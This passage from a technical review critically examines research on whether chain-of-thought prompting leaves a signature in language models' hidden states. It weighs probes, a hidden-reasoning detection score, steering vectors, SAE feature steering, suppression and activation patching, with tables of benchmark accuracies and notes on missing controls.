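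The successful probe in *Reasoning Theater* combined tokens and reached 87.98% on MMLU, while ordinary linear probes on one token reached at most 31.85% (guessing gives 25%). Cox and colleagues' linear probe had an easier task, so the results don't conflict. Their probe always used the same token and predicted the meaning of the answer, "yes" or "no". The probes in *Reasoning Theater* had to work anywhere in a long chain and predict an arbitrary letter from A to D.

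### The Hidden CoT Detection Score

Singh and colleagues wanted to detect reasoning when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They gave Qwen3-4B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Thinking each question under a step-by-step prompt, a direct prompt and a neutral prompt, which held only the question and a standard line about being a helpful assistant. Their score measures which of the other two conditions the neutral one resembles:

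$$\text{HCDS} = D(f_{\text{neutral}}, f_{\text{direct}}) - D(f_{\text{neutral}}, f_{\text{step}}).$$

Here $f$ is a list of six measurements and $D$ is the distance between two such lists. If the neutral response is 3 units from the direct one and 1 unit from the step-by-step one, the score is $+2$. The measurements are:

- the time taken per token
- the model's average uncertainty about the next token
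- how that uncertainty changes over the response
- whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded
- how much accuracy falls after an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog
- how much accuracy falls when the researchers set activations at influential steps to zero

On 50 GSM8K questions, the score adjusted for response length was $+1.87$ for the Thinking model and $+1.41$ for the Instruct model. Eight control tests used questions such as "What is 8×6?", which need no chain of reasoning. Five of them had significantly positive scores before the adjustment, but only one was significant after it, and barely. The GSM8K result did not clearly replicate on StrategyQA, where the adjusted score was not significant for the Instruct model and, for the Thinking model, came mainly from one measurement of uncertainty.

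The word "hidden" is misleading, because the models usually wrote a lot under the neutral prompt. On StrategyQA, the Instruct model's median response was 254 tokens with the neutral prompt, 372 with the step-by-step prompt and 6 with the direct one. A positive score may therefore mean only that the model writes out its reasoning unless told not to. Singh and colleagues themselves say that the score doesn't prove that an unseen chain of reasoning exists.

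Adjusting for length can't fully solve this problem. If reasoning makes the model's responses longer, removing the effect of length also removes part of the effect of reasoning. And where every direct response has about six tokens and nearly every other response has more than a hundred, the adjustment relies on a straight line drawn across a wide gap in the data.

The score also depends heavily on how researchers set up the conditions. The Thinking model kept reasoning when told to stop, so Singh and colleagues inserted a finished thinking block before its direct and neutral responses. Without that block in the neutral responses, simple arithmetic scored $+2.15$ and GSM8K only $+1.02$ before the length adjustment, though a measure of reasoning should score GSM8K higher. In an earlier abstract, Singh and colleagues also reported the opposite ranking of the models, with $+1.79$ to $+2.38$ for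 Instruct and $+0.33$ to $+0.60$ for Thinking.

The low accuracies are another reason for caution. Both models answered only 40% of the GSM8K questions correctly with the step-by-step prompt, less than half the accuracy Pushkin and colleagues measured for an older but larger Qwen model. Accuracy this low suggests a problem with the length limit or with how the answers were extracted, and three of the six measurements depend on those answers.

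The score can support the modest claim that, on grade-school mathematics, these two models behave by default more as if told to reason than as if told to answer immediately. It offers almost no evidence about a signature in the hidden states, because only the last of the six measurements involves them, and that measurement was zero or undefined for at least 94% of responses. Where it wasn't zero in the main run, it was negative slightly more often than positive.

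## Does adding or removing the signature change what the model does?

Since a probe only reads hidden states, researchers who want to know whether a signature causes reasoning have to change the states while the model runs and look at what it writes. The simplest change is steering, which adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the hidden state at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

Here $v$ might be the difference in means between step-by-step and direct prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model starts writing steps under a direct prompt once $v$ is added, then $v$ is sufficient to trigger written reasoning. The opposite test removes the pattern under a step-by-step prompt, for example by subtracting the part of the state that lies along $v$:

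$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v, \qquad \hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert .$$

If the model then stops reasoning, it needed the pattern. A third method, patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another.

A probe can detect a signature that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose each hidden state consisted of two numbers, and the phrase raised both from 0 to 1. Suppose also that later layers used only the second number, which determines whether the model writes out steps. A probe on the first number would identify the prompt perfectly, but raising that number to 1 under a direct prompt would change nothing. Adding the difference in means, $(1,1)$, would make the model write out steps, but only because it raises the second number.

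### A steering vector without a baseline

Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector from prompts close to the phrase. They took about 300 questions: 72 from BIG-Bench Lite, 125 from the exam benchmark MMLU and 100 from GSM8K. To each question they added either an instruction to answer "thinking step by step" or an instruction to answer immediately without elaboration. They let the model respond, averaged its activations over token positions, including the text it had generated, and subtracted:

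$$v = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_t\, a_t(q_{\text{step}}) - \mathbb{E}_t\, a_t(q_{\text{direct}})\Big].$$

They then replaced the instruction with the vector, adding it either once while the model processed the prompt or at every generated token with a much lower strength. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, prompted | Steered once | Steered at every token | Mistral 7B, prompted | Steered once | Steered at every token |
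|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.9 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 48.2 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| ARC (science questions) | 80.5 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| SAT mathematics | 59.1 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 |

In most rows, steering matches or slightly beats the step-by-step prompt. But the comparison lacks two conditions needed to interpret these numbers: the same model with neither prompt nor vector, and the same model with a random vector of equal length. The first matters a lot here because this Llama model scored 73.3% on GSM8K without any added instruction in Hu and colleagues' tests. It probably writes out its steps anyway, in which case the vector had no step-by-step reasoning to trigger.

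Their own example from Mistral supports this, since the model reasons both with and without steering. The question is how many people four schools send to a tournament if each sends two teams, each with five players and a coach. Without steering, the model lists both teams in numbered steps, then multiplies 4 by 6 instead of by 12 and answers 24. With steering, it writes nearly the same steps and answers 48. The vector may have made the model more careful, or the small disturbance may have happened to change one line.

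Zhang and Viteri also used a grid search to choose the layer and strength, but don't say which questions they ran it on. If they used the test questions, some of the five-point gain on GSM8K comes from picking the best of many settings.

### From direct answers to written steps

He and colleagues start from a direct prompt that suppresses the reasoning steps, so their experiments can show whether steering brings the steps back. They tried two kinds of vector, each applied only at the first generation step. One was the difference in means at the last token of the prompt, and the other came from SAE features ranked by how much the prompt changed them.

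To steer with a feature, they raised its activation from $z_k$ to a higher value $\tilde z_k$, decoded the features before and after, and added the difference to the original hidden state. For a single feature this reduces to

$$h' = h + (\tilde z_k - z_k)\, d_k ,$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction. Steering with one SAE feature is therefore ordinary steering along a single line. What differs between the methods is how the researchers find the line.

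| Model and task | Direct (%) | Difference in means (%) | SAE features (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logical deduction | 50.8 | 56.0 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, logical deduction | 83.2 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, logical deduction | 59.6 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 |

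The first row is the best evidence that the difference between these two prompts can cause written reasoning. Adding the difference in means once, before the first token, recovers 80% of the gap between direct and step-by-step accuracy. The average response grows from 17 tokens to 88, compared with 234 for the step-by-step prompt, so the model is no longer just giving a number. Using feature 8629 alone gives slightly higher accuracy, with an average response of 83 tokens.

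The same direction has much less effect on other tasks. On logical deduction, Llama's responses averaged 3 tokens with or without steering by the difference in means, so the extra five points did not come from written steps. He and colleagues calculated the direction from GSM8K questions, and they suggest that it depends too much on that dataset.

The difference in means had no effect on Qwen3-4B. The two prompts for this model also turn its built-in thinking on and off, so the difference may mostly reflect that setting rather than whatever starts the reasoning. But five SAE features together made the model write steps, even though the prompt told it not to think.

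The comparison between the two methods is biased towards the features. He and colleagues had picked the features for how well they steered the model. They tested the difference in means at the layer chosen for the features and tuned only its strength. A fairer comparison would also have tuned its layer.

Steering the feature also had a large effect in a thinking model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Under a direct prompt, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 36.8% to 74.8% and average response length from 66 tokens to 651, close to the step-by-step prompt's 77.4% and 694 tokens. In the two Llama models, adding the same kind of steering to a prompt that already asks for steps raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 84.1% in the smaller model and from 96.1% to 96.5% in the larger. This would be expected if the prompt had already activated the feature, though the larger model also had almost no room to improve.

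### A reasoning mode or a first word?

He et al. examined Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens on a GSM8K question. Without steering, these were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16 and 12. Steering made "Let" the most likely first token.

That change could explain much of the rest, because each token depends on those before it. A model that has written "Let" will probably continue with something like "Let's" and a worked solution. Kojima and colleagues relied on the same effect when they placed "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer. Feature 8629 might put the model into a general state of reasoning, or it might only raise the probability of a few opening words, which then make a worked solution more likely.

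The results on timing fit either account. When He and colleagues steered with this feature at a later step instead of the first, the effect dropped sharply and soon almost vanished. By then, a direct response has usually begun with a number, and many have already ended. The effect of steering with the ten highest-ranked features faded more gradually, so some of those features may affect more than the opening.

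A simple control would separate the two accounts: force the direct response to begin with "Let", without intervening on the hidden states, and measure accuracy. If accuracy still reached 73.3%, a reasoning mode would not be needed to explain the result. He and colleagues report no such test.

Feature 8629 is also unlikely to be what normally starts the reasoning in Llama. Its activations suggest that it is at or near zero in most responses to an ordinary step-by-step prompt, yet the model writes steps in nearly all of them. So increasing its activation is enough to start the reasoning, but the phrase seems to work mainly through other mechanisms.

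### Random features

In an appendix, He and colleagues test whether any strong disturbance at the first step could stop a model from answering immediately, as it usually does. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with randomly chosen features from the same layer, in ten runs. Accuracy averaged 26.1% (standard deviation 3.4 points), compared with 24.5% without steering and 73.3% with feature 8629. Responses with the random features averaged 29 tokens.

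This result is much clearer than the one Sahoo and colleagues got from random directions, five of which did as well as the chosen one. But because He and colleagues scaled each push to the feature's typical activation before the SAE's threshold, a random feature with small typical values received a small push. Testing random vectors of exactly the same length as the effective one would settle whether the size of the push matters. The control also covers only one of their six models, and it does not cover the difference in means.

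### Suppression and general damage

He and colleagues tested whether a model needs its features by giving Qwen3-4B the step-by-step prompt and suppressing the 25 highest-ranked features at layer 29. At every token of the prompt and the response, they calculated what the active features contributed to the hidden state and subtracted a multiple of that contribution.

| Task | Direct prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | With suppression (%) | Average tokens before and after |
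|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.5 | 61.1 | 12.1 | 421, 479 |
| Logical deduction | 83.2 | 98.8 | 62.8 | 458, 401 |
| GPQA | 32.8 | 18.8 | 21.7 | 510, 476 |

They take the drop on the first two tasks as evidence that the features contribute to reasoning, and the long responses as evidence that length alone isn't enough for reasoning. Both readings are possible, but general damage to the model would explain the numbers at least as well.

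Suppression took away something that the model uses for direct answers as well as for step-by-step reasoning, such as its ability to keep track of numbers and names. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 12.1%, about a third of the 34.5% it achieves when answering directly, and its accuracy on logical deduction ended 20 points below the direct prompt. It also kept writing at length. If suppression had only turned off step-by-step reasoning, the model should have given short answers about as accurate as those it gives to the direct prompt.

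A limit on response length may account for part of the GSM8K result. Step-by-step responses to GPQA averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests that the software cut them off at 512. That would also explain why accuracy was 18.8% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, the suppressed responses came within 33 tokens of it on average, and many may have stopped before reaching an answer. The responses on logical deduction vary too much in length for a limit of 512, so such a limit doesn't explain the drop there.

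He and colleagues ran the random-feature control only for steering, so it does not help here. Subtracting 25 random features of similar size would show how much damage any such subtraction does. Suppressing the chosen features under the direct prompt would be just as informative. If that also reduced accuracy from 34.5% to about 12%, the features would have no special connection to step-by-step reasoning.

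### Small gains in base models

The large effects so far come from models tuned to follow instructions, which readily write out steps unless the prompt tells them not to. Wang and colleagues tried to elicit reasoning from base models, using a question with no instruction. They built their directions from responses rather than prompts, by comparing the hidden states of correct worked solutions with those of direct or irrelevant answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The third column uses the weight vector of a linear probe as the direction, and the last uses Wang and colleagues' own nonlinear method.

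| Model | No steering (%) | Difference in means (%) | Linear probe's direction (%) | Gradient method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 | 13.4 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6 | 23.6 | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

The linear directions help a little in most cases, but "Let's think step by step" helps much more. In Wang and Xu's tests, the phrase more than doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues fixed the strength of every linear direction at 1, which may have been too weak. When they did vary the strength of the probe's direction, accuracy improved up to a strength of about 2, and then both accuracy and the quality of the language collapsed.

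Wang and colleagues' own method gives the clearest evidence that a hidden state can be classified as "reasoned" without leading the model to write out much reasoning. The method uses the classifier that distinguishes reasoned from direct responses. It changes the hidden state in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's probability of "reasoned", with a penalty for moving too far from the original state. It stops when the probability passes a threshold or after 200 steps. GPT-4o then rated how much reasoning the responses contained, from 0 for a bare answer to 1 for a detailed chain of thought. With the threshold at 0.99, the average rating for Mistral-7B on GSM8K was 0.27, so the responses contained little reasoning even though the classifier gave the altered states a very high probability of "reasoned".

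Højer and colleagues contrasted correct answers with wrong answers or with random strings of characters, and never compared a step-by-step prompt with a direct one. Wang and colleagues credit them with the difference-in-means method but wrongly describe it as a contrast between reasoned and direct examples. A direction built from correct and wrong answers may improve accuracy without making the model write more steps. One built from answers and random strings may mostly separate sensible text from noise. Gains from either direction are evidence that steering can help on reasoning tasks, but not that a signature of "Let's think step by step" causes reasoning.

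### Thinking models and vectors that refine reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has a direction that clearly separates its thinking tokens from its answer tokens, but adding that direction at one layer gives only partial control. One test puts a passage of thinking where the answer belongs and an answer where the thinking belongs. The model gives each passage a lower log-probability there than in its proper place. If the direction fully controlled whether the model was thinking or answering, adding it should close this gap.

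At the best layer and strength, steering towards thinking closes about 40% of the gap on average and steering towards answering closes about 10%, but the effect varies from prompt to prompt. Adding the direction at all five layers from 15 to 19 changes the style of the text more reliably, though only example responses support that. A single attention head in layer 2 accounts for nearly all of the difference that the closing marker makes to the final hidden state in short prompts, but not in longer ones. So the pattern is not a simple on-off control, even though it flips abruptly at the marker.

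Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, used steering to improve the reasoning of models already told to "think step by step". They gave a model each question and its correct answer, once with a written solution in between and once without, and averaged the difference in activations over the answer's tokens. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it solved new problems with the same instruction. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points in one model and 1.1 in the other, compared with the instruction alone.

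These gains depend on the layer. Adding the vector tended to help in shallow and deep layers, but in the middle layers it had little effect or did some harm. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was lower than with the prompt alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning happens in the middle layers, where states vary too much between problems for one average vector to fit. They got steadier results by training a vector to imitate the effect of the written solution. A trained vector can show that some direction helps, but because it was trained to have that effect, it may not resemble anything the phrase produces.

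### Copying features and states between prompts

Patching uses states that a model has actually produced, which avoids having to choose a strength. Chen and colleagues copied SAE features from a run with three worked examples into a run with the question alone. They wrote the patched feature vector as

$$z_{\text{patch}}[S] = z_{\text{CoT}}[S], \qquad z_{\text{patch}}[\bar S] = z_{\text{plain}}[\bar S],$$

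where $S$ is the set of copied features and $\bar S$ is all the others. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Pythia-2.8B, copying just two features raised it by more than 3.2, which with natural logarithms is about a 25-fold increase in probability. In Pythia-70M, copying features gave no reliable benefit and often did harm.

A 25-fold increase may still be tiny in absolute terms, since it could raise an answer's probability from only 0.01% to 0.25%. The measure also involves no written steps, so it can't show that the model began to reason.

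The control result is more troubling, because randomly chosen features often raised the probability of the right answer more than the features that differed most between the prompts. This may be because useful information is widely spread, as Chen and colleagues conclude. It could also happen if the model initially gives a wrong answer high probability, since almost any disturbance that makes its prediction less certain will then make the right answer more probable. Copying a feature by number from one prompt to the other may be such a disturbance, because each prompt has its own SAE and the same number need not refer to the same feature in both.

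Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied whole hidden states from step-by-step runs into direct ones. They ran each GSM8K question under both prompts, replaced the hidden state of the direct prompt's last token with that of one chain-of-thought token at the same layer, and let the model write its response. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half the layers. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the questions with the direct prompt alone, but at least one replacement led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the questions.

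That second figure overstates how well patching works, because a typical question allows more than 2,000 patches and counts as a success if any one of them works. The success rate of individual patches, which is a better measure, averaged about 20% in early layers and 30% in middle and late ones, still well above 8.7%.

The position of the copied token matters more for our question. States from the first quarter of the chain worked more often than later ones, but the model needed room to write. With enough room, one fixed early position and layer was sufficient for up to 80% of the questions, while the best single position and layer in any later quarter reached at most 24%. A token at the start of a chain comes before most of the calculation, so its state is unlikely to hold the final answer and more plausibly passes on the start of a worked solution. When a patch led to a full chain of thought,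 the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it led to a bare answer.

Disturbance also accounts for some of this. Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. The model still produced the right answer in 20.7% of cases. The sample leans towards easier questions because it contains only patches that had worked, but the content of the copied state still can't explain every success.

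### A separate direction for every question

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas reported the largest gains from steering a direct prompt. For each question in the 25 tasks of their probing experiment, they averaged the states that gave the correct answer when copied into the direct prompt ($c^+$) and those that did not ($c^-$), and formed the direction

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^- .$$

They then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model respond.

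| Last state of the direct prompt | LLaMA 3.1 8B (%) | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| Turned to the question's own $d$ | 85 | 19 | 86 | 19 |
| Turned to the question's own $c^-$ | 9 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Turned to the task's average $d$ | 46 | 8 | 50 | 15 |
| Step-by-step prompt instead | 69 | 197 | 77 | 245 |

With a separate direction for each question, LLaMA gets more answers right than with a full chain of thought and writes a tenth as much. To build each direction, the method tests an average of 185 states and sorts them using the correct answer, so it can't be used on a question whose answer isn't already known. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy did not improve.

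This selection could also improve answers without putting the model into a step-by-step mode. If the answer to a question is "yes", the states that succeed when copied may simply be those that make the model say "yes", and the ones that fail may make it say "no". Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Then $d$ has the value $1 - 0.5\times(-1) = 1.5$ in that position, and turning the state towards $d$ produces "yes" without any reasoning. For a question whose answer is "no", the value is −1.5. The average over equal numbers of both is zero, so a shared direction would do nothing, as the table shows for the average over each task.

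On Boolean Expressions, a task with true-or-false answers, adding each question's own direction raises LLaMA's accuracy from 58% to 100%, with an average response of 3 tokens. The model writes no steps, so the direction must either supply the answer or cause the model to calculate it internally. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The row for $c^-$ is further evidence against a general mode. The $c^-$ states come from the same chains of thought as the successful ones, so they should carry any signature that the step-by-step prompt leaves throughout the chain. But turning the direct prompt's state towards their average makes LLaMA write responses of about 4 tokens, nearly all of them wrong. So making the state resemble one from the middle of a chain of thought isn't enough to make the model write a chain of thought.

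Arithmetic is the exception. On GSM8K, LLaMA scores 9% with the direct prompt and 86% with each question's own direction, and it writes out short equations, using 39 tokens instead of 179. Each task's average direction also helps, raising accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on Multistep Arithmetic. Qwen shows similar gains on both tasks, but neither model gains more than ten points from an average direction on any other task. The answers in these two tasks are many different numbers, so an average over hundreds of questions can hardly contain the right one for each. It more likely contains whatever prompts the model to work the problem out.
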